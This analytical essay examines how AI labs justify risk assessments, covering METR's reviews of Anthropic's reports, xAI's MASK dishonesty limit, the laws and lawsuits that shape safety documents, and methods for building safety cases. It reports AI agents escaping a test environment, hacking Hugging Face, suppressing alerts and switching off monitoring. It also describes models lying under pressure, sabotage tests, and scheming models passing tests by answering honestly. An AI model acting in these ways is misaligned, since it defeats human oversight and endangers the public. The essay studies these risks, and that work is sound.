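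Anthropic revised its report in response to METR's review. METR had asked more than two dozen questions, and after the revisions it withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. One of the significant objections was that Anthropic had considered mainly the dangers of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for success, when earlier stages could also produce bad goals. The other was that Anthropic had not been clear enough about what abilities a model would need for sabotage. METR wanted a clearer description, preferably a testable one.

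Anthropic settled some other points in private, so METR saw a stronger case than the public did. One private answer revealed that Anthropic's experiments on whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed were flawed, and that the model had probably done worse than the published results suggested. The flaws therefore probably made the model look more dangerous than it was, the opposite of what one would expect from a lab slanting its figures to make its model look safer. Afterwards, METR worried slightly less about that ability but thought it a little more likely that other experiments contained undetected errors.

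The second review dealt with Anthropic's February claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because Opus 4.6 had fallen short in METR's own tests and because nobody had reported the model automating an important field of research in the months since its release. Anthropic could not have cited those months of public use when it first made the claim.

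Anthropic also argued that the model could not fully automate research, and treated this as enough to show that the risk was low. METR pointed out that a model could still speed up AI progress enormously if it ran every experiment while humans chose the direction.

Anthropic could veto both of METR's reviews because the two organisations were still trying out the process. It didn't do so, though METR reworded one minor point in the first review to protect confidential information.

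### A survey of 16 employees

In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, relying mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. Both reviews criticised this evidence. Anthropic relied on the survey because most of its automated tests had become too easy. According to the system card, as quoted in *The Memo* (2026), they "no longer provide useful evidence" for ruling out that level of ability.

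The key survey question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had thought the chance was 40%, the survey would have shown a unanimous "unlikely". METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write any percentage.

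Eleven of the 16 people chose "unlikely", three said a replacement was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the five who gave the more worrying answers. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. According to Anthropic, none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no".

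Following up with only one side biases a survey even if nobody applies any pressure. Suppose eight of 16 people think a replacement is likely and eight don't, but a quarter of each group misread the question and give the wrong answer. The mistakes cancel out, so the survey correctly shows eight against eight. If a manager then talks only to the people who answered "likely", two of them will correct their answers and the count will fall to six, while the two who wrongly answered "unlikely" won't get a chance to correct theirs.

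The form may also have influenced people's answers. Its title included the safety level at stake, its first line described the survey as one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out, and the table with the crucial question listed abilities "we don't expect to see". Staff who read this could guess which answer Anthropic expected, and in Tetlock's experiments people shifted towards an audience's views when they knew what those views were. METR considered the framing a minor problem. It worried more that people are poor judges of how much AI affects their work, as it had found in an earlier trial with software developers. The estimates of increased productivity that *The Memo* quotes from the system card ranged from 30% to 700%.

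So the survey could not show that the risk was very low, and Anthropic's summary of it was wrong about one of the 16 people. It is unknown whether the follow-up changed anyone's honest opinion. METR saw only summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed people hard. Anthropic had published the five original answers in the system card, where outsiders could criticise them. Anthropic told METR that the person who never answered "was clearly answering something different", and METR expected it to correct the count.

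Mowshowitz reacted to the survey with "Yikes", but he wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic was right to release the model with its existing safeguards and that every other lab had a worse system.

### xAI's limit on lying

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, did what critics often ask labs to do and published a number in advance. In its Risk Management Framework, xAI (2025) wrote that it would deploy a system only if its dishonesty rate was "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". This was its only numerical limit for the risk of losing control of a model.

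*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduced MASK, a set of questions that measures honesty separately from accuracy. Testers ask a model a question neutrally to find out what it believes, then ask again in a situation that pushes it to lie. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model answers yes here but no when asked neutrally, it has lied.

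The best-known criticism is *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (Stein-Perlman, 2025), by a researcher who tracks labs' safety practices. Stein-Perlman mainly objects that MASK measures whether a model will lie when its instructions favour a particular answer, which has little to do with whether it has dangerous goals of its own. A scheming model might answer honestly because it suspects a test. Even if the test were relevant, he thinks 50% would be far too high. A model that doesn't lie may be dodging the question, so a low rate of lying doesn't mean it usually tells the truth. Grok 2, for example, lied in 63% of cases and was honest in only 14%.

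xAI gave no reason for choosing 50%. Grok 4, which was already on sale, scored 43%, so xAI may have picked a limit that its main model could pass. It may also just have liked a round number. Scores for later models appear in Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy*, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, which uses the company's new name:

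| Model | Dishonesty rate | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | MASK |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | MASK |
| Grok 4 Fast | 47% with reasoning, 63% without | MASK |
| Grok 4.1 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | MASK |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | Modified MASK |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.67% | MASK-Rectified |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.90% | MASK-Rectified |

xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 about a week after publishing its limit on MASK scores, and the model broke that limit. In *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), xAI argued that the risk was low because the model had weaker dangerous abilities than Grok 4. It added that people would use the model for programming and not as a general assistant, so its MASK score was not a serious concern. These are sensible points, but Stein-Perlman notes that the framework made no exception for weak models or particular uses. If a model's abilities and uses matter more than its MASK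 score, xAI should have included them in the limit.

Several of the other 2025 scores are just below 50%, a little like the pollution readings that Gujarat's auditors placed just under the legal limit. With so few models, this could easily be chance. xAI also disclosed scores of 63% and 71.9%, which a company faking compliance would be unlikely to do. The limit is only weakly connected to catastrophe, and xAI clearly breached it once. The scores don't show why xAI chose the test or the 50% limit. About a week after publishing his criticism, Stein-Perlman wrote that xAI had not replied.

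xAI kept the limit when it revised the framework in December 2025, but it no longer applies. The version that xAI (2026) put into effect on June 30 doesn't mention MASK or give any numerical threshold. It promises an overall judgement based on all the evidence, with a margin of safety. Since the old limit revealed so little about catastrophic risk, dropping it may not have made anyone less safe. But outsiders could at least check the old rule, and that is how they knew that xAI had broken it.

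The test has also changed. In MASK-Rectified, SpaceXAI no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. This correction is reasonable because a model that plays a zoo employee may not be trying to deceive anyone. But the company gives no score for Grok 4.6 under the old grading, so readers can't tell how much of the fall from 27% to below 2% came from more honest models and how much from the new rule.

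### Scores without a danger level

Stein-Perlman's broader complaint was that xAI's reports gave test results without explaining what result would have been dangerous. Grok 4's scores on hacking tests were well above the example limits in an earlier draft of the framework, and xAI didn't say how it interpreted them. It relied instead on outside testing that had found the model less capable than a human professional. The first version of the model card named Britain's AI Security Institute as the tester. Within two days, xAI had removed the name but kept the claim. It didn't announce the change, and Stein-Perlman didn't know the reason for it.

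xAI also reported that Grok 4 answered at most 1% of harmful requests in its main tests. The following week, the model still complied when Stein-Perlman asked how to make a nerve agent. He suspected that xAI's test questions stated their harmful purpose too openly, which would make them unusually easy to refuse. If so, the 1% was a true figure that told readers little about real users. He thought Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind ran much better tests, though they were inconsistent in explaining their results.

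xAI's reports in 2026 contain more tests, but readers still have trouble connecting them to a conclusion. In April, xAI reported that Grok 4.20 solved 53% of a set of hacking challenges, up from 43% for Grok 4. It concluded that the model did not substantially increase the risk because it was no better than the leading models. Any lab that keeps pace with its competitors could say the same, however dangerous all their models become.

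In August, SpaceXAI wrote that Grok 4.6 was below the "safety thresholds" for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge in its framework, but the June version it cites gives no numbers for those thresholds. The model scored 67.4% on a test of solving problems in virology experiments, while the April card gave a human baseline of 22% on that test. The model's score may be below a sensible threshold, but readers can't check. The company also relies on filters for dangerous requests and on its own tests, in which it reports that Grok 4.6 refused all the harmful biology and chemistry questions.

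Anthropic explains its judgements at greater length, but it often explains one model by comparing it with another. In the mid-2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic argued that the model was no more dangerous in biology and chemistry than Claude Mythos 5 and had similar research abilities. This approach is efficient, and convincing if the earlier model was assessed correctly, but otherwise the new assessment repeats the mistake. Anthropic also rated the risk from misalignment "very low" in the card, one step below the rating in its August risk report.

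Anthropic now has a better measure of research automation than the survey. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the results of a test of how well its models can substitute for its researchers. Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Argument can't change these scores, but the percentages alone don't show how close a model is to replacing a person, so Anthropic still had to judge the overall effect. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast. METR later disagreed with that judgement, finding that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold.

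A rating can also be wrong for a reason that no test of the model would reveal. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the report, notes that Anthropic raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in its filters. The earlier rating had assumed that the filters worked, so it could have been too low even if it was every assessor's honest best estimate.

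## How do the demands of boards, investors, courts and regulators differ?

Directors need proof that they took care, and investors expect a company to warn them of dangers. Courts look back at what a company knew, while regulators want documents in advance and can punish a company for false ones. A lab that wants protection from all four has good reason to describe its tests at length and avoid stating a probability. But there is little evidence so far that legal exposure has made labs' documents vaguer.

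### Directors

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk assessment before the board sees it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set out a similar order, in which an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and the board can reverse their decision. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework assigned approval to internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council. Directors may therefore hear about a launch after executives have committed to it, although the people who draft the assessments know from the start that directors may read them.

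Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware companies, and Delaware's courts judge directors mainly on how they reached a decision. If directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal stake, a court will rarely ask whether the decision was right. The directors of Trans Union agreed to sell the company after a two-hour meeting, without reading the agreement. The price was well above the market price, but in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) the Delaware Supreme Court held them liable for failing to inform themselves.

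Delaware lets companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, so shareholders who sue over poor safety oversight usually have to show bad faith. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), shareholders sued over Blue Bell, an ice cream maker that had sold products contaminated with listeria, after which three people died. They alleged that the board had no committee on food safety and no regular way of hearing about it. The court ruled that these allegations were enough for the case to go ahead. In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed a similar case against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX.

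A director who wants legal protection needs minutes that record regular safety reports and sensible questions about them. Whether a report put the risk at 1% or 4% matters much less. This is process accountability, and as in the forecasting tournament where raters scored people's reasoning without seeing their probabilities, it puts little pressure on anyone to get the number right.

A high risk estimate can also create a legal problem. Directors who knowingly ignore a warning may be acting in bad faith, and shareholders who have grounds to suspect wrongdoing can ask to inspect board papers. The board has to respond if an executive writes "4% chance of catastrophe", whereas "low, with continued monitoring" requires less action from everyone. But directors aren't under legal pressure to launch. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders'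 profits against other people's interests, so they can defend a costly delay.

### Investors

A company that sells shares to the American public must first file a document describing the main risks to its business. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the document contains an important false statement or is misleading because it leaves out a fact. The company can't escape liability by proving that it was careful.

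Investors rarely sue a company for warning of a disaster that never happened. Lawyers therefore have good reason to list a risk but little reason to estimate how likely it is. If a lab warns in a filing that its models could contribute to a catastrophe, the wording might be the same whether its assessors put the chance at 0.1% or 5%.

Investors also want to know how much safety will cost them, which pushes a lab the other way. This may be why Anthropic's filing, as Mowshowitz read it, played down the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. But fear of leaving something out may explain why Anthropic told prospective investors in November that it had met its threshold for automated AI research.

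American law treats opinions differently from facts, and a risk rating is largely an opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that an honest opinion in a securities filing is not a false statement of fact just because it proves wrong. But a company can be liable if it doesn't hold the opinion, or if it misleads a reasonable investor by leaving out facts about how it formed the opinion. Suppose a lab writes "we believe the risk is low" when its own assessors have put the risk at 4% and called that high. Leaving out the assessors' figure could make the lab liable. The lab could avoid this problem by disclosing the figure, or by having its assessors not record one in the first place.

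### Juries and explicit trade-offs

The best-known evidence that putting numbers on safety decisions can hurt a company in court comes from Kip Viscusi, an economist who studies how people value risks to life. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), he gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service written cases about deaths caused by a car defect. In some versions, the company had calculated whether a safer design was worth the cost. The mock jurors punished these companies more severely than companies that had made no such calculation.

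Companies that put a higher value on a life also tended to fare worse with jurors, even though a higher value justifies spending more on safety. This was probably because jurors used the company's figure as a starting point for the award. American regulators also put a value on a life when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

A real case had shown the danger a year earlier, in 1999, when a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages to six people burned in one of its cars. The jury had seen a 1973 memo in which a company engineer estimated that deaths in fuel fires cost General Motors about $2.40 per car. The judge later cut the damages to about $1.1 billion.

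A lab could easily produce a similar memo. Suppose its staff estimate that stricter filters would reduce the yearly risk of a catastrophe from 4% to 3% but cost $200 million in sales, and the lab decides against them. After a catastrophe, a lawyer would read that calculation to the jury. Without the calculation, the lawyer would have less evidence, but the lab would have chosen its filters without knowing how they affected risk and sales.

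Viscusi's result gives reason to expect labs to be cautious about quantifying risk, but it doesn't prove that they avoid doing so. His subjects read short descriptions and decided without hearing witnesses or deliberating with other jurors. They also judged companies that had weighed safety against cost. Jurors might react less harshly to an assessor who estimates only how likely a catastrophe is, because that assessor hasn't made the same trade-off.

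### A lawsuit that uses a lab's own reports

California's case against OpenAI is an early test of how courts treat a lab's past statements. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued in November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public". He says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

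Some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI itself. As Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Bonta cites the company's disclosure that agents inside it had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. He also cites its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lab's lawyers could conclude from this that it should publish less.

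But in the complaint, the attorney general also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and points out that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. A lab that stopped looking for problems would have fewer embarrassing documents, but it would be more exposed to the accusation that it missed warning signs.

The complaint also contrasts what OpenAI told investigators with what it told the public. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The gap alone doesn't show that OpenAI misled anyone, since the undisclosed incidents may have been minor and the law may not have required OpenAI to publish them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles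 it out over a problem every major lab has found, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports.

Bonta wants up to $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation. If a court counted each of the roughly 53 unpublished incidents as one violation, each entity would owe at most about $133,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Other ways of counting could produce a much larger total. He also wants orders that would change how OpenAI works and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. Judges, not juries, decide claims under the unfair competition law he relies on, so Viscusi's findings apply more to suits by injured people than to this one.

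### What regulators make labs write

Regulators, unlike courts, can tell a lab what to write before anything goes wrong. California passed the first American law of this kind, SB 53, in 2025. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 followed. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three include transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The most extensive duties apply to large developers, which California and New York define as those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

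| Law | Main documents | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Public safety framework | In force since January 2026, with a yearly review |
| | Public transparency report | Before a new or substantially changed model is released |
| | Confidential assessment of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| | Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days |
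| New York, RAISE Act | Safety framework and incident reports | From January 2027, with incidents reported within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar documents, plus an independent audit | From January 2027, with yearly audits from 2028 |
| European Union, AI Act and code of practice | Safety framework and a report on each model | Model report due before the model goes on the EU market |

California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could lead to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. But the state doesn't require developers to say how likely such harm is. The EU's code of practice lets developers estimate risk in numbers or words.

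SB 53 forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. This exception should protect an assessor who honestly writes "4%" and turns out to be wrong, but not one who believes 4% and writes "below 1%", if someone can prove the belief. The rule gives a lab a reason to report its best estimate, but also a reason to keep private estimates out of its files.

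The maximum fines vary greatly. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for misleading answers to a request for information. For a lab with yearly revenue of $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million.

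The California Legislature exempted incident reports and assessments of internal use from public records requests. That could make developers more candid, since competitors and journalists can't quote from these reports, though the attorney general can still enforce the law.

California's SB 53 also excludes some serious incidents. Late amendments limited certain kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* describes one kind as a loss of control that results in death or injury. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the incident. A lab can therefore meet every reporting duty without disclosing the near misses from which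 readers would learn most about its risk.

### Who decides what counts as a good answer

A regulator can demand explanations but let the lab decide what to explain. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that this is the main weakness of the European rules. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own tests and request corrections. But the code of practice lets developers decide which of their choices to disclose, and often what counts as an adequate justification.

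Two of Martino Lena's examples come from the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task during a test of its abilities, OpenAI assumed that it could have done the task and counted the refusal as a success. This errs on the side of caution, because it makes the model look more dangerous. OpenAI also reported that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway and relied mainly on its having been trained to behave well. Martino Lena thinks both choices may be defensible, but she objects that OpenAI didn't have to present them as choices, so an outsider could mistake them for technical necessities.

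Britain has even less power over labs. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that the country has no law on frontier AI safety, so the AI Security Institute depends on labs' cooperation. Labs don't have to give it models to test before release, report incidents to it or act when it disagrees with their assessments. Martino Lena points out that Anthropic did not give it early access to Mythos 5.1. A lab may take such testers seriously because they are competent, but it can choose not to answer them.

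California is moving from asking for documents towards checking them. The advocacy group ARI complains in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 holds labs to their own commitments without any systematic way of verifying that they comply. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two further laws. SB 813 creates a way to designate independent organisations that can assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors and standards for their independence. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the register must exist by January 2029, after which unregistered auditors can't carry out the audits it covers. OpenAI supported both laws, while a software trade association warned of conflicting standards.

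The two laws mainly increase the supply of auditors. California had not yet enacted any requirement for independent audits, according to the Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier draft, *SB 813* (2026). Newsom then asked officials, in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), whether the state should require independent checks of labs' frameworks and risk assessments, and whether it should place the checkers inside the labs.

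In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) set out officials' recommendations for regulating AI. The state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards, and it would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It would also have powers to order an emergency shutdown and to limit AI systems that design their own successors. The recommendations are not yet law, but KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026) reports that four legislators have drafted bills based on them, and that Newsom planned to issue an order in December to help agencies prepare for them.

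If the bills pass, a lab's assessors will write for a reader who can test the model and reject their argument. That would be a little closer to the Gujarat experiment, where auditors became more accurate after others began to repeat their measurements. A legal power to stop a release would also make the penalty for reporting a high risk estimate much larger.

### Have the documents become vaguer?

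SB 53 gives labs a reason to be vague because it requires them to follow their own published frameworks. A lab can hardly ever be caught breaking a promise to exercise sound overall judgement, unlike a promise never to release a model that scores above 50%. Lawyers also have a bigger role in deciding what labs publish. ZwillGen, a law firm, advises that legal teams will need to assess what to publish, because misleading disclosures can now bring civil liability. It also warns companies against redacting too much.

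xAI did what this theory predicts when it replaced its numerical limit on dishonesty with an overall judgement, six months after SB 53 took effect. But the limit was a poor measure of danger, so xAI had a good reason to drop it whatever the law required.

Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause is weaker evidence, because Karnofsky began pushing for the retreat months before SB 53 became law. Anthropic has also published longer and more detailed risk reports since the law took effect. A lab could well make vaguer commitments while reporting its findings in more detail. That would fit the incentives, since a broken promise is easier to prove than a misleading description.

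Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework may reduce the pressure to make its Responsible Scaling Policy as cautious and legalistic as a compliance document. When Anthropic introduced the framework in December 2025, it said the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and could go further than the law requires. But the separation gives only partial protection, because an attorney general could still use California's general law on unfair business practices against misleading claims in a voluntary policy. California is already suing OpenAI under that law.

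How much detail labs give also depends on the state. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, lists the level of detail expected in labs' frameworks among the early choices that will affect California's oversight for years. Under SB 53, the state relies on labs to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, but government bodies have the means to check what the labs say. If officials accept general statements, a careful lawyer has no reason to offer more. The report's contributors know the subject well, but some have since moved to Anthropic or to California's emergency services office, so they are not outside observers.

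Two labs are too few to settle the question. A fair test would count the specific, checkable commitments in each lab's documents before and after January 2026, and compare labs the law covers with smaller labs it mostly doesn't cover.

### Candour with outsiders

Investigators can ask for far more than a lab has published. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices in the United States, confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. People at other AI companies had reportedly received similar demands (Axios, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety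 probe*).

The inquiry creates post-decisional accountability for decisions already made and pre-decisional accountability for the next ones, because staff now know that an investigator may read their messages. They may check public claims more carefully against internal evidence, which would be an improvement. They may also stop putting doubts in writing, as some members of the Federal Reserve's committee became less willing to dissent once they knew that transcripts would be published. The inquiry is too recent to show which effect is stronger.

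OpenAI's dismissal of safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni on October 9, 2026 raised the same worry about conversations with outside reviewers. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

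The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and both could be partly true. A lab has a legitimate interest in protecting secrets, and a researcher could break a real rule while trying to give a reviewer a more accurate picture. Whichever account is right, if colleagues believe that a frank answer to METR can get them fired, they will probably send questions through managers and lawyers, and METR will learn less. The three researchers' fear doesn't show how large that effect is, and they have an interest in how people see the dispute. OpenAI later published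 its unwelcome finding about supervising more capable models, so it was still willing to release bad news through official channels.

OpenAI had already faced a backlash in May 2024 for pressing departing employees to sign agreements that would have barred them from criticising the company, as Lawfare recounts. SB 53 now protects some employees who report serious dangers, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies, Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The protected channels include the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not private reviewers such as METR, who are often the outsiders best able to understand what an employee tells them.

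## How can a safety case be designed so that justification helps?

A lab can make a safety case more useful by starting it before there is a conclusion to defend, asking someone to argue that the model is dangerous, and separating the people who estimate the risk from those who decide on the release. Some evidence from experiments and other industries supports these choices, but almost nobody has tested them in an AI lab.

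### Before the results come in

Starting a safety case during training gives a lab time to act on what it finds. By a week before launch, the lab can change little except the wording. Feakins and colleagues therefore want developers to begin a safety case with the first design decisions and keep it up to date until they retire the system. They warn that a document written only to confirm that a finished product is safe becomes "paper safety".

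The closest thing to a test in a lab is Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. Sam Bowman, who worked on it, describes it in a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025). The report took about six months and came out long after the model, so it couldn't affect the launch. But the writers found that a problem with file permissions, which nobody had been tracking, mattered for two or three of the nine routes to catastrophe they were studying. If they had started during training, Anthropic could have fixed the problem before release. Bowman advises other labs to start very early. This is one participant's account of one report, but it gives a practical reason to start early that doesn't depend on psychology.

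*Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (2017) recommends building the argument on techniques that engineers already use at the design stage to find out what could go wrong. Their first task is "to show that there are hazards", and the findings are used to argue for safety only later. This order should reduce confirmation bias, although a team can still search half-heartedly for hazards it hopes not to find.

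Before anyone sees a result, the lab should write down its tests and what each result would mean. NASA officials kept finding reasons to accept cracked turbine blades. That would have been harder if they had agreed beforehand that a crack was a failure. The lab needs to set more than a pass mark, because when Anthropic's September model scored above the 0.80 mark on virology, staff still had to decide what that meant. A lab could decide in advance, for example, that any score above 0.80 triggers a longer test by outside experts. Nobody has compared labs that fix such rules in advance with labs that don't.

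The wording of claims about testing also needs care. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby point out that almost any system will eventually pass a given number of tests if failures along the way are ignored. The claim should be that the system passed that many tests in a row and that testers saw no other failures.

The lab should also name its reviewers at this stage, without telling staff which way the reviewers lean. In Tetlock's experiments, people thought hardest when they knew in advance they would have to explain themselves to someone whose views they didn't know. A lab could publish a list of six qualified reviewers and pick two by lot once a draft exists, though no lab appears to have tried this. Naming reviewers early also helps with logistics, since Bowman says it took several attempts to work out what METR should ask for and which files Anthropic should share.

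### Separating the estimate from the decision

Before the release decision, each assessor should privately record a best estimate and a range, such as "4%, between 1% and 10%". This would provide the kind of second estimate that exposed the German banks. Anyone who saw "below 1%" in the published report could then ask why it differed from the private record.

The lab could make the range checkable by defining it as the interval that the assessor is 90% confident will contain the estimate after three more months of testing. It could then count how often later estimates fell inside their ranges, even if no catastrophe happened. This would test how well assessors predict their own changes of mind, but not whether the 4% estimate was right.

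The people who estimate a model's risk shouldn't also decide whether to release it. At Anthropic, the same two executives approve the risk assessment and the deployment plans. In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposes that outsiders without a financial interest should ideally write the whole report. They would work inside the company with an employee's access but outside its chain of command. He admits that colleagues might tell them less for fear that it would be published. The best evidence for separating the roles comes from other fields, such as the independent testing of space shuttle software, and it doesn't show how much separation would achieve on its own.

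A log should record each change to the risk estimate, with the date and the reason. If an assessor is honest and well calibrated, new evidence should not move the estimate in a predictable direction on average. The estimate may still fall more often than it rises. For example, an estimate of 4% might fall to 3% nine times out of ten, but the tenth time it should rise to 13%. If a lab's estimates drift down before every launch and never jump up, somebody is probably biasing them downward. The log has to separate changes caused by new evidence from changes caused by new safeguards, because a safeguard such as a better filter does reduce the risk. It would take many releases to see a pattern, and nobody has published such a log from an AI lab.

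Reviewers' pay should come from a source the lab doesn't control. The evidence for this is unusually good. Auditors in Gujarat became far more accurate after a reform that included central payment, although the reform's other changes may explain part of the improvement. According to Bowman, METR had no financial relationship with Anthropic when it reviewed the pilot report. But a reviewer who takes no money from a lab can still depend on it for data and access, and may review it leniently to keep them. A central fund would work better if reviewers also had a legal right to see the evidence.

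### Assurance 2.0 and the search for doubts

Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's method for writing a safety case that a sceptic can challenge point by point. The writers first build a positive case from claims, arguments and evidence. They then look for defeaters, which are reasons the case might be wrong, and finally decide whether they can accept the doubts that remain.

In the positive case, each step should be deductive, meaning that if the supporting claims are true, the conclusion must be true. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives an imaginary example about cyberattacks. A lab claims that it can spot a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. It supports this with time limits for noticing the attack, revising its safety case and switching off the model. The conclusion follows only if no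 time passes between these steps, so the method requires the writers to add that as a separate claim, which readers can then question.

Defeaters come in three kinds. Suppose the lab cites a successful drill as evidence that it would switch off the model within a day. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as the lab having taken four days last year. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as the drill having covered only one data centre. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the drill, even if sound, doesn't support the claim. For example, executives losing millions of dollars an hour might not follow the procedure. Writers must answer every defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. They should stop looking for defeaters only when they can't think of any credible new information that would change the decision.

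This standard is demanding, and it depends on the imagination of the people looking. But it makes people write down their preemptive self-criticism, so someone can inspect it.

Bloomfield and Rushby also want writers to report how much each piece of evidence adds and to check whether it would also fit the opposite claim. An assessor who was already 96% sure that a model was safe can truthfully report 96% confidence after a test that nearly every dangerous model would also pass, even though the test added almost nothing.

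Writers tend to judge their own arguments leniently, so a lab should also require a written case that the system is unsafe. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby call this a countercase and suggest giving it to a different team. That team's job is easier in one respect, because a single strong objection to the safety case can be enough. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that a fully independent team may raise irrelevant doubts, so the team could start from the main case and try to refute its claims. As of 2020, they had not yet evaluated how useful countercases were.

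Anthropic has tried something close to this. For the pilot report, a separate internal team with the same information as the writers checked the facts and wrote a critique. The team disagreed with some of the framing but accepted the conclusion. Barrett, Fox and colleagues also cite an outside review of a missile defence system in which reviewers found a risk of accidental launch. A person involved said it helped that the reviewers had no strong bias towards confirming the system was safe.

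The same paper compares writers and challengers to defence lawyers and prosecutors, whose opposite biases roughly cancel out. That seems optimistic for an AI lab. Twenty writers with six months will usually outargue two challengers with a fortnight, and the judge may be an executive who wants to launch. For the biases to cancel out, the challengers would need comparable time and access, and someone neutral would have to hear both sides.

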